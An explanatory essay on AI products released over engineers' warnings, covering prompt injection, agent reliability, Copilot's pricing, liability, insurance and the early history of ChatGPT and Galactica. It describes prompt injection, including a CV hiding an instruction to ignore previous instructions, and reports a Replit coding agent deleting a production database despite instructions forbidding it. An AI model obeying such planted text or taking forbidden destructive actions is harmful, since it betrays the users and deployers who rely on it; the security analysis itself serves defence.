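# When AI products that engineers called unsafe succeed commercially, and when the warnings prove right

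## What do engineers object to when an AI product ships early?

Companies often release AI products while engineers are still warning that they are too insecure, too unreliable or too hard to scale. This has happened with chatbots, coding tools, personal assistants and driverless taxis. Some of these products became very large businesses, companies withdrew others, and a few sold well while the harm engineers had described also occurred. Here, a warning is a public or internal claim that a product has such a problem, made before release or soon after. The deployer is the company or person who puts an AI system into use and decides its settings.

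Sometimes one engineer argues both sides. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, recalls a talk he gave in San Francisco on 21 October 2025 to users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He told them that they should always use a setting that lets the tool act without asking permission, and then that they should never use it. The audience cheered only the first recommendation.

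Claude Code is an agent, which Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) defines as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or some other stopping point. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code can read files by default but must ask a person for approval, through a permission prompt, before it changes a file or runs most commands. Willison warned against letting an agent act with nobody watching, but this was also what made the tool worth having. With the prompts off, he had finished three side projects in 48 hours. One took 40 minutes and three further instructions, and he ate breakfast while it ran.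 He said that the tool felt like a completely different product in this mode.

### Security

Willison's reason for "never" was prompt injection, an attack in which text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the system then follows. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this just by sending in a CV, without access to the recruiter's computers.

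Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's document arrive in one stream of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and the model predicts the next token from the whole stream. David C therefore thinks programmers may never fully fix prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

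*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented while instructions and data share one internal representation with no enforced separation between them. The proof covers current designs, leaving room for different ones, and doesn't establish how often attacks will work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several candidate alternatives, including external policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. It considers today's delimiters and written warnings useful, but not a hard security boundary.

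How much an attacker gains depends on what the system can reach. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) states the security objection most clearly: an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email assistant has all three, since anyone can write to it, the inbox holds password-reset messages, and the assistant can forward them to an attacker who asks. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the injected text still affects what the assistant writes. Willison named 17 products in which he or other researchers had found such vulnerabilities between 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way to send data out, though the models could still follow the malicious text.

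A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach, works on the same principle. Anthropic argues that a sandbox for an agent has to restrict both files and network, because a hijacked agent with open network access could send out the keys that log a programmer in to other machines, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Engineers describe the aim as limiting the blast radius, which Kang (2025), in a presentation for Amazon Web Services, defines as the maximum impact that a system failure might have. Giving an agent only the keys to a test account with a strict spending limit doesn't make prompt injection less likely, but it reduces the loss if the keys are stolen. Permission prompts are also supposed to limit damage, but people who see too many of them tend to approve without reading.

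### Reliability

Engineers who object on reliability grounds say that the system makes mistakes on ordinary requests, even when nobody is attacking it, and that nobody can predict which requests it will get wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such failures, including a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

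The same researchers, at Princeton, tried to measure the problem. They ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service, repeating each task five times under the same conditions. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five runs. The researchers scored consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate, and averaging over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

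The formula is easier to understand by comparing two agents that are each right 80% of the time. The first solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and fails the same 20%, so its deployer can find out which tasks to keep away from it. The second has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each run, so the deployer has to check everything. The formula gives the first agent a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36.

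Ordinary software testing assumes fairly consistent behavior. A conventional program that passes a test today will normally pass it tomorrow, and a bug, once fixed, usually stays fixed. A language model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. Users can also phrase their requests however they like, so no set of tests covers every input. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, much as "end my plan" rewords "cancel my subscription", and found that many models did worse, some much more than others. Over 24 months of model releases, they saw only small gains in overall reliability, although accuracy rose substantially and the newest models broke the rules of their tasks much less often. They acknowledge that their two benchmarks are a narrow base. Deployers may also get better results with other supporting software.

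Whether unreliability matters depends on who checks the output. According to Rabanser and colleagues, coding assistants are widely used despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant when someone reviews its work, but unacceptable when its output is final.

In September 2025 *The Economist* recommended roughly that AI engineers build in a margin for error, as Victorian engineers did when they overbuilt because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison (2026) mostly accepted the comparison but not for security, because attackers seek out weak spots rather than hitting them by chance. A simple calculation supports his objection. Suppose a filter stops 95% of malicious messages, the kind of figure vendors advertise, and an attacker tries 20 different wordings, each with an independent 5%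 chance of getting through. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, while a deployer who spots the failed attempts and cuts the attacker off can lower the probability.

### Scalability

A product can also work well in a trial but fail or cost too much to run when many people use it. For most software, one more user costs the seller very little, but a language model has to compute every answer afresh, and an agent may work for hours on one request.

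The code-hosting company GitHub ran into this with its coding assistant, Copilot. It charged individual subscribers a flat monthly price, $10 for the Pro plan, and a quick question could cost the customer the same as an agent session lasting several hours. In April 2026 GitHub paused new sign-ups for its paid individual plans and tightened usage limits. *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* explained that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the price of the plan. The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics* dates the change to 20 April. GitHub (2026) then conceded in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing* that its pricing model was "no longer sustainable", and from 1 June it charged by the amount of computation. The Pro plan still cost $10, but that now bought $10 of usage. Individual sign-ups were still paused that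 day, though GitHub (2026) promised to reopen them in the coming weeks.

The scaling problem was serious enough for a company to turn away paying customers. But the problem was with the price, and Copilot continued.

### Four claims in one warning

When engineers say an AI product isn't safe to ship, they are usually making up to four claims: that it has a flaw, that the flaw will cause failures often, that the failures will be severe, and that the product will therefore fail in the market. We made this division to compare the cases that follow, but parts of it have precedents. Rabanser and colleagues use a classical formula from risk analysis, in which risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They leave the resulting score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look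 fine on average.

*It's time to be right* (Brooker, 2026), by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, predicts who will use an AI agent from how frequent and how serious its defects are. Almost nobody will use an agent with frequent, serious defects, while people with low-stakes work will use one whose defects are frequent but trivial. Rare but serious defects restrict the product to experts who can review and debug its output, and if defects are both rare and trivial, everybody can use it. This is a hypothesis from a conference talk, not a measurement, and it counts only the defects that users experience. A data leak that users never notice, or that hurts somebody else, may not reduce sales at all. This is one reason a product can fail severely and still sell, and the incentives to ship are another.

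The four claims also need different evidence. One working demonstration is enough to show that a flaw exists. Showing how often the product fails requires a count of failures and a count of uses, and showing how severe the failures are requires some record of what was lost. To show that the product failed in the market, there must be evidence that customers left or that a court or regulator stepped in. Security researchers mostly produce demonstrations, which are excellent evidence of a flaw but little evidence for the other three claims.

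Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection many times, yet ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot all stayed on the market. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) says that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months, and that each time it has not happened. By August 2026, there was also dispute over how often injection attempts succeed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its recent models in Claude Code. Willison replied that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious software package that he did not see how the safeguard could stop.

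### Verdicts and commercial success

Each case below gets one of five verdicts, as of the latest evidence.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Refuted | The flaw was absent, or failures proved much rarer or milder than the warning claimed, over enough use for that to count as evidence |
| Right but affordable | The flaw was real and stayed, and the product continued because somebody bore the cost |
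| Right and repaired | The flaw was real, and the deployer changed the product, its limits or its price enough to remove or contain the problem |
| Right and decisive | The flaw led the deployer to withdraw or close the product, or drove its customers away |
| Not yet settled | The evidence is too thin, or the period too short, to choose among the others |

The verdict applies to the problem the engineers described. If they also predicted that the product would fail commercially, that prediction can be wrong under any heading except "right and decisive". Copilot's flat price belongs under "right and repaired", though the repair moved much of the cost of heavy use from GitHub to its customers.

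Commercial success here means many users, substantial revenue, a sale of the company or product at a high price, or continued operation over years. Revenue figures need care because AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, not money booked in a year. None of these measures guarantees a profit. GitHub, for example, lost money on Copilot's heaviest users.

Adoption, revenue, sale price and years in operation don't measure safety either. People adopt products whose risks they can't see. Revenue leaves out losses that fall on people who never bought the product, and a sale price reflects what the buyer expects to earn. A system can operate for years because no capable attacker has targeted it yet.

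## Why do companies ship over these objections, and who bears the losses?

A company can agree with everything its engineers say about a flaw and still expect to profit from shipping. Suppose releasing the product now gains the company G, and the flaw has a probability p of causing a loss of L, for an expected loss of pL. The company bears a share s of that loss through lawsuits, refunds, repairs and departing customers, and other people bear the rest. Shipping therefore benefits the company when G exceeds spL, but it benefits everyone combined only when G exceeds pL.

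Suppose a company would gain $20 million by shipping a product that has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and the company would bear 20% of that loss. The expected loss is $50 million, of which the company bears $10 million. It ships because it comes out $10 million ahead on average. Everyone else is $40 million worse off on average, so the net expected loss is $30 million. Economists call the $40 million an externality because it falls on people other than the one who decides. The company would have a financial reason to wait only if its share of the loss rose above 40%.

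The share of losses that the company bears also determines whether it pays for a repair. A fix that costs $15 million and halves the probability of failure reduces the total expected loss by $25 million, so it is worth the money for society as a whole. But the company's own expected loss falls by only $5 million, so it doesn't pay for the fix, even if its engineers are right about both the flaw and how to repair it.

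This model assumes that G is the same for the company and for everyone together, which is rarely true. The company's gain includes sales taken from rivals, which are not a gain overall, and excludes whatever the product is worth to users beyond the price they pay. If users gained another $40 million, the total gain would be $60 million and shipping would be worthwhile overall, though the people who gained might not be the people who got hurt. Nobody knows p at launch, and a later section covers how much we can infer about it from a clean record.

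The company's share of the loss, s, also shrinks when the loss exceeds what the company can pay, so it is smallest in the worst disasters. An uninsured company with $100 million in assets can't pay more than $100 million, so if the failure costs $1 billion, s is at most 0.1.

### Security and who pays for its failure

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that security often fails because the people who could protect a system aren't the people who suffer when it fails. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks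 had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

These countries differed in more than their rules of proof, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those rules. But a shortage of money can't explain the result, since the banks that spent more did worse. Anderson argues that American banks spent their money more effectively because they had a motive to.

Losses that fall on strangers are even harder to prevent. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the attacks came from, who could then put pressure on their users.

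Customers can return some of the loss to the maker of an insecure product by paying less for it, but only if they can tell which products are insecure. Anderson borrows George Akerlof's model of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. At that price only the owners of bad cars want to sell, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. By the same reasoning, a company that spends a lot on securing an AI agent may not be able to charge more for it, because its customers can't check the work.

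How much independent testing helps depends on who hires the tester. Anderson complained that vendors who paid for the official security evaluation of their own products looked for the evaluator who would give them the easiest time. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under this system and found none satisfactory. The same concern applies to the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, though it isn't evidence that the result was wrong.

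### Reasons to release early

Companies also have respectable arguments for shipping unfinished products. In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel compared the Unix operating system and the C programming language with Lisp, a language whose designers tried to do the right thing from the start. Unix and C offered perhaps 50% to 80% of what people wanted, but they spread because they were simple and ran on small, cheap machines. After that, far more experts wanted to improve C compilers than Lisp compilers. Gabriel advised releasing half of the right thing, letting people get hooked, and then taking the time to improve it to 90%.

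Gabriel added the condition that the first version has to be "basically good". Missing features make a product less useful, but a missing security boundary lets attackers make it act for them, and more users means more people to attack. If prompt injection follows from the way language models read text, a popular assistant may remain vulnerable to it even as everything else improves.

One of Gabriel's anecdotes shows how Unix stayed simple for its designers by leaving work to other programmers. When something interrupted a program in the middle of a long request to the operating system, the right thing was for the system to recover and carry on. Unix would sometimes return an error code instead, so programmers had to make each program check for it and try again. Gabriel also expected users to get used to a lower standard before the improvements came, which weakens the pressure for a complete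 repair.

The evidence for "worse is better" is thin. *Worse is Better is Worse*, Bourbaki's reply calling Gabriel "dangerously wrong" to publish the idea, says that Gabriel made up the phrase as a slogan in conversation in 1989. Gabriel supports it with one well-chosen comparison and leaves out simple, incomplete systems that nobody adopted.

Another argument for shipping is that some faults appear only in real use, however long a company tests before launch. Air Canada learned of one in February 2023, when a passenger, Jake Moffatt, sent it a screenshot of its website chatbot giving false information about refunds. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that an airline representative admitted the "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt had already overpaid by about C$650 because of the fault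 he helped the airline find.

A company can learn from use without a full release, though. It can start with a few hundred users, or give an agent access only to test accounts, and find many of the same faults while L is still small. Ordinary users also may not find the faults that an attacker finds. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing.) He allows that a single fix may remove a whole class of bugs, which would help the defender a lot.

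Even after a company finds a fault and writes a fix, users may not install it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* cites a 2026 assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in which 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. This is mainly a problem for software that people install themselves, since a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can update it for everyone at once. The next section covers ChatGPT, the best-known test of releasing a product to learn about its faults.

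Competition gives companies a more immediate reason to hurry. In many software markets, a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, extra copies cost almost nothing, and switching to a rival is expensive. Anderson argued that such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early is very valuable. He thought "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was often a perfectly rational policy rather than a moral failing of Bill Gates.

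AI products only partly fit this description. Every answer costs money to compute, as GitHub found with Copilot, and people who only ask a chatbot questions can switch to another fairly easily. An agent connected to a company's email, files and code is harder to replace. But even where being early is profitable, it mostly raises the company's own G. If $15 million of its $20 million gain comes from a rival that would have sold nearly the same product, everyone together gains only $5 million.

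A better argument from competition is that a rival will ship anyway, so holding back prevents little harm. This can be true if the rival's product is just as risky. But every company in the market can make the same argument about its rivals. If they would all prefer to wait but each would lose too much by waiting alone, they need a rule that binds all of them.

Each of these arguments depends on the company being able to add safety later at a tolerable cost. Anderson's account of Windows suggests that this gets harder as a product succeeds. A new platform needs outside developers to write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder, so Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with very little of it. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with an administrator's full powers. By then, enforcing the controls would have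 broken programs that customers relied on. People who rely at work on an agent with full access to their mailbox would likewise complain if its maker took some of that access away.

### Courts

In Moffatt's case, a tribunal shifted the loss back to Air Canada. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48, and took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal when it refused a refund.

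Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called it remarkable. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision doesn't establish that a language model invented the policy, though people often tell the story that way. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the principle applies whether or not it was a language model. But the award is a weak deterrent, because few people sue over a sum this small. If the chatbot had misled a hundred passengers to the same extent and only Moffatt had claimed, the airline would have borne about 1% of the loss.

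### Insurance

Insurance can lower s without anyone noticing. A business usually has a general liability policy, which pays when somebody claims the business injured them or damaged their property. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for an AI failure it never priced. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent.

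Insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the broadest as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Of the two narrower exclusions, one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to policies for products and completed work. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a far wider exclusion. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes it as applying to any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The same article notes that sweeping definitions may backfire, because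 courts read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

It isn't clear how many businesses have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG were among the insurers that had filed by April. But these records are filings with state regulators that allow an insurer to use the wording, and they don't show how many policies contain it. AIG's spokesman told the Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thought wider use would probably follow the filings. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions.

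An exclusion moves the loss from the insurer to the company, so s goes up if the company can pay. If it can't, the victim may recover less. Specialist cover exists but is small compared with the possible losses. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which is 5% of the $1 billion failure in the example above. The head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, said the largest AI developers would like to buy billions in cover that does not exist.

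Where insurers do sell specialist policies, they often test the system first to estimate how often it makes mistakes. This avoids part of the problem that Anderson saw in evaluations paid for by vendors, because the insurer loses money if its estimate is too low. Insurance could also affect executives personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors if the company had reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. That would make it expensive for directors to ignore a warning, but it would also give them a reason to keep warnings out of writing.

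### European liability and reporting rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show a defect, damage, and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the weakness, which matters for prompt injection because an attacker is always involved.

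The directive also eases the burden of proof, the rule that differed between American and British banks in Anderson's example. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. Under Germany's version of the law, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). For an AI system, this could give a claimant access to test results and internal warnings that outsiders normally don't see.

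The directive doesn't cover much of the loss. Only individuals can claim, so if a coding agent deletes a company's production database, the company would have to rely on its contract or on other law. The directive adds compensation for private data that a defect destroys or corrupts, but this doesn't clearly help someone whose emails an attacker has copied. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for about ten years.

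Many member states were also late in writing the directive into national law. At the start of November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 countries under way and 13 showing no significant progress. The count leaves out Germany, which published its act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no draft law in Ireland on 4 December, five days before the deadline, which the Irish government had promised to meet. The UK's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, but only in a consultation.

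Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Most of the act's other requirements start in December 2027.

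Reporting doesn't itself make the company pay for anything, but it raises s indirectly, because users who know that a product has exposed them can leave or sue. It should also give the authorities a better idea of p than researchers' demonstrations can. But a demonstration with no real attacker doesn't count as active exploitation, and a chatbot misquoting a refund policy isn't a security incident. The duty covers old products, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that it depends on what the manufacturer knows and doesn't require a search through everything it has ever sold. A company that monitors its products poorly will therefore have less to report.

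## Were the early critics of ChatGPT proved wrong?

In 2022 Google, Meta and OpenAI each had a language model that could state falsehoods fluently. Google kept its conversational model, LaMDA, away from the general public. Meta put Galactica, a model for scientists, online in November and took the demonstration down after three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, and it became one of the fastest-growing services ever. Most of what ChatGPT's critics predicted had little to do with how many people would use it, so its popularity is weak evidence that they were wrong.

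### Three models with the same flaw

In January 2022, Google researchers wrote in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) that the language models of the time tended to produce plausible but incorrect statements. In one of their examples, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. Her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s, after Miró's career, which ran from 1918 to the late 1960s.

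Google's researchers trained LaMDA to look things up before it answered. The model wrote a draft, sent queries to a search system, and revised the draft to match the results. In the Gascoigne example, the search found nothing to support the claim about Miró, so the model replaced it with a sourced remark about her work in Japanese flower arrangement. With this step, 73.2% of the responses that made claims about the world could be traced to a known source. Some of the remaining responses may have been accurate, and a source can itself be wrong. But LaMDA still did far worse than people who had the same search tools.

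From August 2022, Google let people try LaMDA only through an app that limited them to structured scenarios. After ChatGPT became popular, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether they had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" in giving wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022) explains that if a Google chatbot spread misinformation, people might stop trusting Google's search results. The same false answer could therefore harm Google more than OpenAI, which had no search engine to protect.

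Meta said less about risk when it launched Galactica. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Galactica* how they trained the model on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text, including 48 million papers. They presented it as evidence that language models could become "a new interface for science", and used it to help write the paper, including to recommend missing citations. They also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many built around common misconceptions. The largest version of Galactica picked the right answer 26% of the time, against 21% and 19% for two other large models. The researchers concluded that carefully chosen training text doesn't solve the problem by itself, and that some way of verifying a model's output was "critical for production applications".

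Meta AI (2022) listed researchers who study language models as the main intended users of Galactica. But Meta advertised it to the public much more broadly, saying it could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more, according to VentureBeat (2023). People who tried it on that basis got confident falsehoods, some of them offensive. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) described its output as "alarmingly plausible nonsense". They published on 29 November, the day before ChatGPT came out.

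OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview to learn about its strengths and weaknesses. In the announcement, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. OpenAI had no source of truth to check answers against during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions that it could answer correctly. And people wrote example answers for the model to imitate based on their own knowledge, although the ideal answer depended on what the model had learned.

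OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT for conversation. Its trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored answers, and adjusted ChatGPT to score well. Taylor and colleagues had instead mixed examples of tasks into Galactica's training text, and they acknowledged that they hadn't compared this with tuning the model to follow instructions. A reporter at VentureBeat, who had been disappointed to learn that Galactica produced antisemitic content, asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes and was glad to find some safeguards.

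The tuning didn't stop ChatGPT from making things up, though. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* pointed out at launch that researchers had protested against Galactica over the same problem. So the flaw can't by itself explain why Meta withdrew one product and OpenAI kept the other. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, blamed the gap between what people expected of Galactica and what it could do, and told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations. This seems plausible, since invented facts make a literature review useless to a scientist but don't spoil a comic poem. But ChatGPT differed from Galactica in its tuning, its subject matter and how its maker described it, and we can't separate these causes with so few cases.

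Google's caution didn't last. By March 2023 it was preparing its own ChatGPT rival, Bard. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the head of the project assured employees that Bard was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Google later put AI answers into search too, accepting the risk in the product it had wanted to protect. Its head of search, Liz Reid, told staff that "occasional problems" wouldn't hold these features back, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

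### Was ChatGPT as unreliable as critics said?

On 12 December 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one of the broadest early attacks. *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022) called systems like ChatGPT "inherently unreliable, frequently making errors of both reasoning and fact". Marcus warned that such a system, if asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, might reply that porcelain helps to balance the milk's nutrients. OpenAI had already conceded that the flaw existed, so they disagreed about how often it caused failures and how bad those failures were.

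The best early evidence of how often ChatGPT was wrong came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, its moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. In a statement that Willison (2022) quoted on 6 December, they said these answers had "a high rate of being incorrect" but "typically look like they might be good". Users had posted thousands of them, many without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Spotting a bad answer often required a close reading by someone who knew the subject, and the volunteers who normally maintained the site's quality couldn't keep up.

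The moderators gave no figure for the error rate, but even a moderate rate would have caused trouble. If it takes one minute to generate and post an answer and ten minutes to check it, someone who posts for an hour creates ten hours of work for the volunteers, who have to read the correct answers as well as the wrong ones. According to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, ChatGPT wrote with more finesse, detail and coherence than earlier models but shared their weaknesses, so readers could no longer spot a bad answer by its clumsy writing.

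A person who asks ChatGPT for a draft letter can handle its mistakes more easily than a Stack Overflow moderator can, because the person knows what they wanted and can fix the draft or throw it away. This is probably part of why a product too unreliable for Stack Overflow could still attract so many users.

Models have improved since 2022, but not enough to make the criticism obsolete. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, but they tested agents doing tasks rather than chatbots answering everyday questions, so we can't use their finding to estimate how often ChatGPT now makes false statements. No single percentage could describe that rate, because it depends heavily on what people ask. TruthfulQA mostly contains questions that are easy to get wrong, while Thoppilan and colleagues scored LaMDA on responses in ordinary dialogue. Galactica's 26% and LaMDA's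 73.2% measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the two models.

Meanwhile, people have come to rely on ChatGPT for more serious questions. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million users asked ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). At a hypothetical rate of one dangerously wrong answer per 10,000 users, that would be 4,000 people a day. A product can become more accurate and still harm more people as its use grows.

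### The predicted flood of misinformation

Marcus worried more about deliberate lies than about mistakes. He argued that propagandists could automate language models and run them for almost nothing, and that false statements wouldn't hinder people who wanted to deceive. He cited a 2016 report from RAND, a research organisation, on a Russian method of propaganda that relies on volume and confusion rather than consistent messages. He wrote that Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 election, while a custom language model now cost less than $500,000. He concluded that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation".

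This argument gives good reason to expect cheaper propaganda, but less reason to expect it to work better. A propagandist still has to get people to read the material and believe it, and a language model doesn't necessarily make either easier. Stack Overflow, which Marcus called the first front of the wave, is weak evidence for his prediction because most of the people who swamped the site were not malicious, as he acknowledged, and moderators noticed the problem within days.

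His prediction is also hard to test. He didn't say when the wave would arrive or how much misinformation would count as one. Successful propaganda may leave no trace, because it works best when nobody identifies it. Neither society's survival nor individual fakes are therefore enough to show whether he was right.

Marcus had better support for his claim that withdrawing a product wouldn't withdraw the technology. Meta had released Galactica and published a paper explaining how it built the model, so anyone with the skills could reproduce or reuse it. Snoswell and Burgess also noted that the model's code was still available after critics got Meta to disable the demonstration.

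Because of this, Meta asked researchers to fill out a form to get its next model, Llama, in February 2023. Someone leaked the model online within about a week.

### Could the companies serve everyone?

Marcus wrote that these systems "cost almost nothing to operate", which turned out to describe OpenAI's costs poorly. ChatGPT had outages early on, and OpenAI introduced paid plans and usage limits. A cost per answer that is trivial for a propagandist can still add up to an enormous total for the company that serves everybody. If an answer costs one cent, a propagandist can generate 100,000 posts for $1,000, but 100 million people who each ask ten questions a week cost the company $10 million a week.

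Forecasting demand is a separate difficulty. In 2026 Anthropic said that it had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year and had seen growth of about 80-fold, annualised. If we treat this as compound growth, usage roughly tripled in three months, when the plan allowed for an increase of about 78%. A company that buys enough computers for a 78% increase will run short if usage triples, even if every part of its system works as designed.

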